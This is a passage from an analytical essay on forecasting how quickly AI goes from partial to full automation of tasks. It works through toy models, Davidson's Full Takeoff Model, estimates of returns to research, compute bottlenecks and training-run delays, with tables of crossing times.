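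The effect of such a limit depends on how much of the gap AI would otherwise cross faster than the limit allows. If k is 1, a tenfold cap takes effect at 90% automation, when little time would remain even without the cap. If k is 3, it takes effect at 54%, with more than half of the gap still to go. The times below are for a gap of 4 OOMs and baseline growth of 1 OOM a year, with all growth accelerating.

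| Largest speed-up | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 22.5 months | 16.5 months |
| 5x | 20.4 months | 11.4 months |
| 10x | 19.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 100x | 19.2 months | 6.2 months |
| No limit | 19.2 months | 6.1 months |

The tenfold cap raises the factor only from 0.40 to 0.41 for k = 1, but from 0.13 to 0.17 for k = 3. A forecaster who expects k near 1 can ignore how fast research could ultimately go. With a threefold cap, the two values of k give fairly similar answers, so the argument about bottlenecks matters much less.

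Large speed-ups matter far more in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which continues to superintelligence. Their last step would take 95 years with humans only, but it takes 0.16 years because the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human-only times add up to well over a century. (Amdahl's law, from computing, is that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go.) With their medians and the same smoothly rising multiplier, the three steps from superhuman coding to superintelligence take about ten months. If the multiplier never exceeded 25, they would take about five years.

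That comparison shows that the length of their takeoff depends on multipliers far outside anything people have observed, though it doesn't show which forecast is right. The time to cross from 20% to 100% of tasks depends much less on those multipliers.

### If automation follows an S-shaped curve

METR's model replaces the straight line between effective compute and the automated share with an S-shaped curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of effective compute. The automated share therefore rises faster with each OOM until AI can do half of the tasks, and then more slowly. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 0.65 and 1.8 OOMs. The curve never reaches 100%, so calculating a crossing time requires a lower end point, such as 99%.

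On this curve, the distance from 20% to 99% is between 3.9 and 10.9 OOMs. These are AI research tasks, so the distance isn't a direct estimate of the gap for the whole economy. With k = 1, the crossing time works out neatly. If L is the number of OOMs needed to go from 50% to 73%,

T = (L / b) × ln(0.99 / 0.2)

At a baseline of 1 OOM a year, the crossing takes between 1.0 and 2.9 years, compared with 3.9 to 10.9 at constant speed. The factor is 0.27, lower than the 0.40 for a straight line, because the difficult final tasks make up much of the distance. Going from 90% to 99% accounts for 40% of the distance but only 6% of the time. A long tail of difficult tasks therefore adds little delay if AI can still speed up research while people do the rest. With METR's weaker response to labour, or a low cap on the speed-up, the tail would take longer.

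The crossing time on this curve also depends on the starting point. METR assumes that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. With k = 1, reaching 99% takes twice as long from 25% as from 50%.

### When the crossing takes months and when it takes years

A forecaster can tell whether a set of assumptions implies a crossing of under a year by comparing the time at constant speed, W/b, with a threshold. The thresholds below assume a straight line from 20% to 100%.

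| Assumptions about AI's help | Threshold if k = 1 | Threshold if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up all growth, no cap | 2.5 years | 7.8 years |
| Speeds up all growth, at most tenfold | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Speeds up half of growth, no cap | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Speeds up half of growth, at most tenfold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

Davidson's central gap width and original baseline growth rate give a crossing time of eight years at constant speed. This is above every threshold, so the crossing never takes less than a year. With the newer baseline of about 1.2 OOMs a year, a 4-OOM gap takes 3.4 years at constant speed, which is short enough for acceleration to bring the crossing under a year if k is 3, but not if k is 1. If k is 1, the crossing takes less than a year only if the gap is narrower than about 2 to 3 OOMs.

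The exponent k may rise during the crossing, because AI labour is likely to be scarcer early on than later. Suppose k is 1 for the first half of a 4-OOM gap and 3 for the second half, with a baseline of 1 OOM a year. The crossing then takes 1.2 years, including 12 days for the second half. If only half of the growth accelerates, the crossing takes 1.5 years. Both results are closer to the k = 1 figures than to the k = 3 figures, because most of the time passes before abundant AI labour starts to help. Crossing a 4-OOM gap in a few months would require AI to speed up research severalfold while people still do most of the tasks.

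## Correcting for diminishing returns, scarce compute and waiting time

The crossing times above assume that doubling research always doubles progress. For a gap of 4 OOMs and a baseline of 1 OOM a year, they were 1.6 years if AI only keeps pace with people and six months if AI labour is unlimited. In practice, discoveries get harder to make, experiments need scarce compute, training runs take time, and chip factories take time to build. Allowing for harder discoveries and scarce compute can lengthen the 1.6 years to 3.4 years and the six months to 2.6 years, though the evidence for the size of each correction is weak.

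### The research law

Economists often model innovation with an equation that, as Ord recounts, Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of software and E is research input. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises progress by only about half, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β describes how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

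growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Software grows at a constant rate only if research input rises enough to offset the increase in A^β. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input. The same ratio applies to cumulative research, because after a long period of steady growth the cumulative total grows as fast as the yearly input.

Davidson's 2023 figure of 1.25 software doublings per doubling of cumulative research input is an estimate of r. Improving software by a factor of F then takes F^(1/1.25), or F^0.8, times as much cumulative research. One OOM of improvement takes about 6.3 times as much, 2 OOMs take about 40 times and 4 OOMs take almost 1,600 times. Each OOM therefore needs more than six times as much new research as the one before it.

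### Why the speed-up fades across a wide gap

Baseline growth already accounts for some of the diminishing returns, because human effort and investment keep rising. The correction applies to the extra progress from AI. If AI advances software faster than people would have alone, researchers also reach the harder problems sooner.

Suppose AI suddenly multiplies research input by ten, and the multiplier stays at ten while human effort keeps growing as before. With λ = 1 and r = 1.25, software at first improves ten times as fast, then slows towards its baseline rate. It ends up 1.25 OOMs ahead of where it would otherwise have been. To get further ahead, AI would have to multiply research input by more than ten.

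| Improvement in software | Average speed-up over that improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.25 OOMs | 8.1 |
| 0.5 OOMs | 6.5 |
| 1 OOM | 4.3 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.3 |
| 4 OOMs | 1.5 |

The instant speed-up is therefore a fair guide to a narrow gap and a poor guide to a wide one.

During the crossing, AI's help also grows, which partly makes up for the harder problems. If x is the distance covered in OOMs, t the time in years, b the baseline and M the speed-up from AI, then with λ = 1

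speed = b × M × 10^(−β(x − bt))

The last factor shrinks as software gets further ahead of the human-only schedule. The table below applies this to the straight-line gap from 20% to 100%, with a baseline of 1 OOM a year. As before, k is 1 if AI only keeps pace with people and 3 if AI labour is unlimited. For simplicity, the calculation uses the software law with r = 1.25 for all effective compute.

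| Width | Time if k = 1 | Multiple of uncorrected time | Time if k = 3 | Multiple of uncorrected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.5 years | 1.2 | 0.2 years | 1.3 |
| 2 OOMs | 1.2 years | 1.5 | 0.4 years | 1.7 |
| 4 OOMs | 2.8 years | 1.7 | 1.4 years | 2.7 |
| 8 OOMs | 6.4 years | 2.0 | 4.2 years | 4.1 |

If r is 2.5, the value that Davidson halved to be cautious, crossing 4 OOMs takes 2.3 years for k = 1 and about ten months for k = 3. If r is only 0.5, it takes 3.3 years for k = 1 and 2.3 years for k = 3. AI still speeds up progress when returns diminish steeply, because the share of research it does keeps rising.

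A λ below 1 separately reduces how much AI speeds up progress. If AI multiplies research input by M, progress speeds up by only M^λ, so the exponent k becomes λ × k. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a λ of 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for its value. With that λ, a k of 1 falls to 0.6 and the 4-OOM crossing takes 2.2 years instead of 1.6, while a k of 3 falls to 1.8 and the crossing takes just under a year instead of six months. These times don't yet account for discoveries getting harder.

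But AI could provide faster researchers as well as more of them. λ penalises adding researchers because they duplicate each other's work, and a single AI that does a month's thinking in a day adds no duplication. Davidson and Houlden therefore apply the penalty to extra copies but not to extra speed. In their simplest model, thirty times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast.

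### Estimates of the returns to research

The value of r also affects progress after the crossing, when AI does all the research and research input grows in step with software. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, even with a fixed supply of compute, and slows down if r is below 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field and output by existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include 1.

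Paper counts miss a lot of relevant research. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that contributed much to residual connections, which language models use to pass information past some of a network's layers. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was constant. Some of the fitted values of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable than its two parts.

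They also tried a measure that doesn't rely on papers. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending has grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research input grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is just under 1. This measure leaves out academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower input growth and raise r.

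Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. All of these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so gains that depended on scale, like the transformer's, may look as if they came from research alone.

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it one consideration at a time:

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
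| Better training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are largely guesses, and they almost cancel out, which is a little suspicious, but the evidence does seem to support a wide range around 1. Their r already includes a penalty for scarce compute, while Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9 doesn't, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

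### How fast progress could accelerate after the crossing

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI does all AI research. The averages over the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The calculation goes like this:

1. With research input proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
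3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts at full automation, so the 17 months don't include the time it takes to get there from partial automation. It also assumes research starts at today's speed, although research that AI had just taken over would probably already be faster.

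The result depends a good deal on λ, even for a given r. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls from 1.40 to 1, the highest value the theory normally allows, the time rises from 17 months to 23. With a λ of 0.6, it is about three years.

Davidson and Houlden do include an initial jump. They imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. In their simulations, which hold compute fixed, there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They warn that these figures may be too high, because the weaker AI of the preceding years would already have found many of the easy improvements. For the same reason, a forecaster who calculates a fast crossing shouldn't start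 the next stage with r as high as it was at the beginning.

### Compute for experiments

If AI multiplies the number of ideas but not the compute for testing them, progress may speed up much less than research labour does.

A common way to represent this is

research input = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

where α is the weight on labour. If AI multiplies labour by M, research input rises only by M^α. Ho and Whitfill take the weights from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That would give compute 59%, and broader ways of counting give up to 75%, so they use two-thirds. With compute held fixed, this cuts r to a third of its earlier value and puts all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden give labour a weight of one half.

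This problem affects the crossing less than the period after it, because the supply of chips keeps growing and baseline growth already reflects that. The correction applies to AI's extra labour. The table below adds the corrections one after another for a 4-OOM gap and a baseline of 1 OOM a year, at which people alone would take four years.

| Corrections included | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |
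| Researchers duplicate work (λ = 0.6) | 2.2 years | 1.0 years |
| Labour has half the weight in research (α = 0.5) | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Discoveries get harder (λ/β = 1.25) | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |

The estimate in the last row is probably somewhat too slow, because it discounts all of AI's work as if it came from extra copies rather than faster thinking. But it shows that moderate corrections can together remove most of the acceleration.

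The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of compute to some extent. Research would speed up less if it strictly needed both. How well labour can replace compute depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the two. They are good substitutes if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, even unlimited labour with fixed compute can speed research up only to a certain limit.

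*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee.

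They did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then tried another specification, in which the input alongside labour is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay. This specification gives an estimate of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

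So the answer depends on whether AI research needs experiments near the frontier, and the data are too poor to show whether it does. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it "could be badly wrong". It also means that the regression partly explains training compute with itself, which may be why the fit is almost perfect. The more optimistic result is also unreliable, because calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although the paper describes its results as qualitatively unchanged.

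### How much could labour do with limited compute?

A σ slightly below 1 would hardly affect the crossing time. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), unlimited AI labour and fixed compute could make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 would put this ceiling above 300 times. Speed-ups that large would come only near the end of the gap, when little time remains. A ρ of −0.5 would limit the speed-up to fourfold, which would roughly double the uncorrected k = 3 crossing time but add only a few months to the k = 1 crossing time.

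Researchers may also be able to get by with less compute per idea. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results at large scale from very small training runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck, and AI would have to keep getting better at it. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for large training runs and for experiments in the same proportion, and frontier training runs then grow in effective compute. Improvements made after the initial training are more promising, since they often need much less compute.

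Davidson and Houlden summarise a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, in which an AI company keeps all its compute but has only a thirtieth of its present researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. If progress there would be far slower, labour must matter a great deal, and 30 times as many researchers as at present, thinking 30 times as fast, might greatly speed up progress.

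The second step doesn't follow from the intuition about the slow company, though the intuition itself is convincing. With equal weights and ρ = −0.5, cutting labour 900-fold slows research by a factor of 240, while raising it 900-fold speeds research up by a factor of only 3.7. Similarly, knowing that a kitchen with one cook and ten ovens would produce little food doesn't help us predict how much it would produce with a thousand cooks and the same ten ovens. The thought experiment does show that compute alone doesn't produce progress.

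Surveys can ask researchers directly about the speed-up, which is the quantity of interest. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five researchers considered the same 900-fold increase in labour. They expected AI progress as a whole to be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software drives half of progress, software progress would have to be about 10 times as fast to produce that fivefold speed-up. In another set of interviews, researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down by 40%. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 is roughly 900^0.3, which implies that progress rises with labour raised to the power 0.3. METR's forecasting model uses exponents from 0.1 to 0.35, a range that includes this value. The agreement mildly supports a large correction, but all of these figures are opinions about conditions that nobody has worked in.

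A company with a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only by taking chips from other uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, and treats each as a possible bottleneck.

### Waiting for training runs

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around a loop of AI improving AI the "generation time". Redesigning the software that surrounds a model and manages its work can take seconds, designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and developing a successor to the light-based machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord doesn't expect the fastest loops to offer a way around the slow ones, because he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. An AI that rewrites the software around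 itself can improve only so much if the model inside stays the same.

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If AI's help increases only when a new model finishes training, the crossing takes longer. With a new model every three months, a 4-OOM gap and no other corrections, it takes 1.8 years instead of 1.6 for k = 1, and nine months instead of six for k = 3. With a new model every six months, it takes two years for k = 1 and one year for k = 3. The added time is roughly the length of one training run, which matters much more for a crossing of six months than for one of several years.

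The fast case also requires implausibly large improvements. To go from partial to full automation in nine months, researchers would have to find 1.4 orders of magnitude of improvement in the third quarter, nearly a 30-fold gain, with help from a model that can do less than half of all tasks.

Developers could avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using better algorithms to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden account for this by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software efficiency. Doubling the pace therefore takes about six doublings of software efficiency instead of five. This changes their headline probabilities by at most two percentage points. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise finds that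 training time slows progress but that there are plausible ways around it. The assumption that runs can keep getting shorter is the weak point. If they can't fall below some minimum, Ord's limit on the growth rate applies.

Some research also has to happen in sequence, however many researchers are available. The law with λ below 1 doesn't capture this, because it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as much research still makes progress 4,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that nobody could get infinite progress in five minutes, even with infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher.

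They describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, who has since written *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). In his equation, the quality of existing software and the amount of research are complements, so a huge increase in research can't by itself produce an equally large immediate improvement. Researchers have to build one advance before they can start on those that depend on it. This seems more realistic than a fixed λ, but Ho and Whitfill point out that it is harder to estimate. The equation matters most for k = 3, which relies on an enormous amount of AI labour being useful at the same time.

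### Waiting for chips

Hardware is slower still, because a better chip design may need a new factory, which takes two to five years to build.

Ord describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if the factory work for each doubling takes at least a year, only three doublings fit into those four years.

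A crossing that takes months can't rely on feedback that takes years. To check for this, a forecaster should calculate a crossing time, remove AI's effect on any source of growth that couldn't respond within that time, and calculate again. Ordinary growth in hardware and spending stays in the baseline, because chips that companies have already designed and ordered will still arrive.

With the newer baseline of 1.2 OOMs a year, if AI speeds up both software and chip research, crossing 4 OOMs takes about 1.7 years for k = 1 and eight months for k = 3, before the other corrections. Removing AI's effect on chip research raises these to 1.9 years and just over nine months. The difference is small because most of the acceleration comes from software in either case. The second calculation also excludes help from new chip factories and faster economic growth, but the fast estimates hardly depend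 on either.

If going from partial to full automation took five or ten years, it would be a mistake to ignore hardware progress. Better chips would reach data centres in time to run more AI researchers and more experiments, which would ease the shortage of compute.

### Tasks that resist automation

All of these calculations assume the share of tasks left to people falls to zero, but a few research tasks might resist automation for years.

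In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of human-only tasks by μ%. With a μ of 0.5, a hundredfold improvement cuts that share to a tenth of its starting value, and a ten-thousandfold improvement would cut it from 80% to 0.8%. The share never reaches zero, but if it shrinks fast enough, people can become a steadily weaker constraint. The paper doesn't account for shortages of compute for training and experiments.

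Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek studied the automation of software and hardware research together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, they found that automating both fast enough could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow research.

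Progress in either software or hardware speeds up research in both, because the amount of AI labour depends on both the efficiency of the software and the number of operations the chips perform. Under the research law, if AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce, growth accelerates when the returns (r) in the two fields add up to more than 1. Software progress with an r of 0.6 would slow down by itself, but it would accelerate if combined with hardware research with an r of 0.5.

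That condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. The hardware half of the feedback loop still depends on factories, so it could help a slow transition from partial to full automation but would come too late for one that has to finish within a year.

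## What full simulations of the crossing find

The calculations so far fixed the baseline and AI's help in advance, then corrected for one complication at a time. A simulation lets all of these affect one another over time. The most detailed simulation is the Full Takeoff Model from Davidson's 2023 report. With his best guesses for every input, going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes about five years. When the inputs vary over their plausible ranges, the median is about three years. Both results depend on growth rates that now look too low.

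### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The model moves forward in short steps of time, and each step goes like this:

1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and the budget for the largest training run to get that run's effective compute.
2. Read off the share of tasks that AI of this size can perform, and check that there is enough computing power to run the copies that would take those tasks over.
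3. Divide the world's workers, equipment and computing power between hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy. People whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining ones.
4. Calculate how much software, chips and GDP improve as a result, and how much more the next training run can cost.
5. Start again with the new values.

The second step needs a curve that links effective compute to the automated share. In the model's code, this curve is close to the straight line from the earlier calculations. With a gap of 4 OOMs that ends at 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³², 50% at 10³³·⁷ and 100% at 10³⁶. A run of 10³³ gives 37.5%, compared with 40% on the straight line. Research tasks have a separate curve with slightly lower compute requirements, so AI can do them a little sooner.

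On this curve, AI reaches the 6% mark that triggers wake-up at about 10³⁰·⁷, or 1.3 OOMs before the crossing starts. Investment then starts growing much faster, though it doesn't jump to a new level immediately. Annual growth rises from about 4% to 17% for the people and equipment in hardware research, and from 20% to 25% for the people in software research. The chip share also starts rising rapidly at that point. Spending on hardware research and spending on the largest run are each capped at about 1% of world GDP.

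Investment in the model does not respond to expected profits. Davidson calls the wake-up assumptions "hacky", and a single switch at 6% is cruder than the real build-up of AI spending. But the switch comes before the crossing starts, so its exact position affects when the crossing happens more than how long it takes.

### From twelve years to three

The eight-year estimate for human effort alone came from a simple spreadsheet model. In the full simulation, human investment alone takes about 12 years to cross the same 4 OOMs, because the simulation includes complications that the spreadsheet left out. For example, new chip designs take time to reach production, and researchers working at the same time hinder one another.

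Turning on automation then cuts the 12 years to about five, a factor of roughly 2.4. This is close to the factor of 2.5 in the toy model where AI only keeps pace with people.

The step from five years to three comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson and Epoch ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which meant running the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Each input was drawn from a range between a value that makes the crossing slow and one that makes it fast, with half the draws on each side of Davidson's best guess. He also linked some of the inputs, so a run with fast growth in one kind of AI spending usually had fast growth in the others, and a run with a high requirement for full automation tended to have a wide gap.

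Some combinations of settings contradict what people already knew. If full automation needs only 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP and the gap is 8 OOMs wide, AI should have been able to do 20% of tasks at 10²² 2020-FLOP, hundreds of times less compute than Google used for PaLM in 2022. The analysis therefore rejected any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, then kept that draw's requirement for full automation and redrew the other settings.

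This rule removes wide gaps much more often than narrow ones. On the model's curve, AI reaches 1% of tasks about 1.5 gap-widths before it reaches 100%. If a run the size of PaLM must fall below the 1% mark, the gap can be at most about 7.8 OOMs when full automation needs 10³⁶, 3.8 when it needs 10³⁰ and 2.4 when it needs 10²⁸. This lowers the median width from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Reducing the five years by the same proportion gives 4.1 years, and the simulated median falls to about four.

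The final one-year reduction in the crossing time comes from random draws in which AI research is much easier to automate than the average job. In those runs, AI has already taken over a large part of research when the wider economy begins the crossing.

### How wide the range is

Davidson also ran the analysis with a lower median requirement for full automation, about 10³¹ instead of 10³⁶. Separately, he adjusted the main results by eye for factors the model leaves out.

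| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower requirement | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

(His summary gives the main 90th percentile as about 11 years, but the detailed results have 12.5.)

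A lower requirement shortens the crossing by ruling out the widest gaps and by leaving more room to raise the chip share, which helps most when the gap is narrow. In the main simulations, most crossings under a year come from runs with a low requirement or runs in which AI has automated much of AI research before the crossing starts.

His own estimate has the same median as the simulations but is more widely spread. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a crossing in under a year, mostly because a sudden jump in ability could carry AI across even a fairly wide gap. Otherwise he expects the crossing to take about 30% longer than the model predicts, because it takes time for companies to put AI to work, for people to change jobs, and for data to be gathered. His figures don't allow for an unusually large effort to slow down for safety.

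The simulated percentiles also leave out every run that doesn't reach full automation before 2100, which is at least a tenth of the runs with the main requirement. Those runs probably have high requirements and slow growth, so including them would lengthen the estimates at the slow end.

In the main simulations, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from automating 20% of software and hardware research tasks to automating 100%, longer than for the whole economy. This can happen even if research is easier to automate, because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, when it gives little help and progress is slower.

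One reason to suspect that three years is too short is that AI took decades to go from the level of human beginners to that of the best players in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson suggests that work might be different. Few people get paid to play at beginner level, so the economically relevant range is narrower. Investment in game-playing programs also grew slowly, and the programs couldn't help with the research. These are good reasons to expect that the crossing won't take decades, but they don't support three years in particular.

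### Which settings matter most

Davidson tested each setting by moving it from its slow value to its fast value while holding the others fixed. In order, these had the largest effect on the length of the crossing:

1. the compute needed for full automation
2. the width of the gap
3. how much researchers get in one another's way when more of them work at once
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than other work
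6. how strongly the tasks left to people hold research back
7. how far running an AI for longer can make up for a smaller training run

The compute requirement for full automation ranks first, even though it isn't part of the simple calculation that divides the width of the gap by the speed of crossing it. It limits how wide the gap can be and affects how much room is left to raise the chip share.

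The order of the seven settings depends partly on how wide a range he gave each one. Growth in human investment isn't among them, but the measured growth of effective compute has turned out to be about twice his starting estimate. At constant speed, doubling that growth rate halves the crossing time, as much as halving the width of the crossing would.

### The last years before full automation

The table gives the simulations' median doubling time for each quantity at different points before full automation. The last column converts the doubling times for software and FLOP per dollar to OOMs a year and adds them.

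| Years before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output | Software and hardware together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years | 0.20 OOMs a year |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 0.24 OOMs a year |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 0.50 OOMs a year |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 2.5 OOMs a year |

(The medians come from different runs, so the sums are only a guide.)

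Progress hardly speeds up between ten and five years before the end of the crossing. Its pace then doubles, and in the last year or two it increases another fivefold. The hand calculations with abundant AI labour showed the same pattern.

The last row is the least believable, because a doubling time of 0.3 years means chips become ten times as cost-effective within a year, and a new chip factory takes much longer than that to build. The model's delay between designing a chip and producing it is only about a year. Without the hardware contribution, progress in that row would be 1.5 OOMs a year instead of 2.5, which would lengthen a three-year crossing by well under a year. The growth in world output is probably too fast as well, as Davidson says, because companies in the model can use new AI as soon as it exists.

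### Why a wider gap brings the end sooner

If the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes the crossing take longer but finish earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Let D be the distance from the largest existing run to full automation, W the width of the gap and b the baseline speed. Let f be the fraction of the constant-speed time that the crossing takes with AI's help. The approach to the gap takes (D − W)/b years and the crossing takes f × W/b, so

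time until full automation = (D − (1 − f) × W) / b

As long as AI helps at all, f is below 1 and a larger W makes the end come sooner. The table uses the 11.5 OOMs from PaLM to 10³⁶. It assumes a baseline of 0.5 OOMs a year and AI that only keeps pace with people, so f is 0.4.

| Width | Years to reach the gap | Years to cross it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 19.0 | 1.6 | 20.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 15.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
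| 8 OOMs | 7.0 | 6.4 | 13.4 |

Widening the gap by one order of magnitude adds 0.8 years to the crossing and takes 1.2 years off the wait for full automation. In the full model, a wider gap also makes wake-up happen earlier. Davidson concludes that full automation will probably come before 2060 unless the requirement is very high *and* the gap is narrow. In that case, AI would give researchers little help until the very end.

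People who want more time to prepare get more years with powerful but limited AI if the crossing is slow, but those years start much sooner.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of the curve?

Critics have questioned how the model's code handles the first 20% of tasks. The code divides the gap into seven equal units and uses the same units to place earlier milestones. AI reaches 10% of tasks 1.5 units before the 20% mark, 5% at 2.5 units before, and 0% at 3.5 units before. Widening the gap therefore also stretches the part of the curve below 20%.

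This has the strange consequence that investors can wake up sooner because the hardest tasks got harder. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than she thought, but doesn't change her mind about the first 20%. She raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the width from 4 OOMs to 7. Wake-up then moves from 10³⁰·⁷ down to 10²⁹·⁷, which is two and a half years sooner at the model's early speed of about 0.4 OOMs a year.

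The objection is right, and the opposite case, a very narrow gap, is worse. A narrow gap compresses the whole curve, so AI goes from doing almost nothing to doing everything within one and a half times the gap's width. Davidson expected the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes it less than half as large.

One critic rewrote the curve so that the milestones below 20% stay a fixed distance from the 20% mark. Wake-up then no longer moves when the hardest tasks get harder. In the example, the crossing takes 11 years with the new curve and 8.6 with the old one. But the new curve also changes where the extra difficulty falls above 20%, as the table shows. The last column covers a third case, where only the harder half of tasks gets harder. The times in the bottom row come from the simple calculation with AI that keeps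 pace with people and a baseline of 0.5 OOMs a year.

| Share of tasks | Original guess | Harder tasks, model's curve | Harder tasks, rewritten curve | Only the top half harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (wake-up) | 10³⁰·⁷ | 10²⁹·⁷ | 10³⁰·⁷ | 10³⁰·⁷ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
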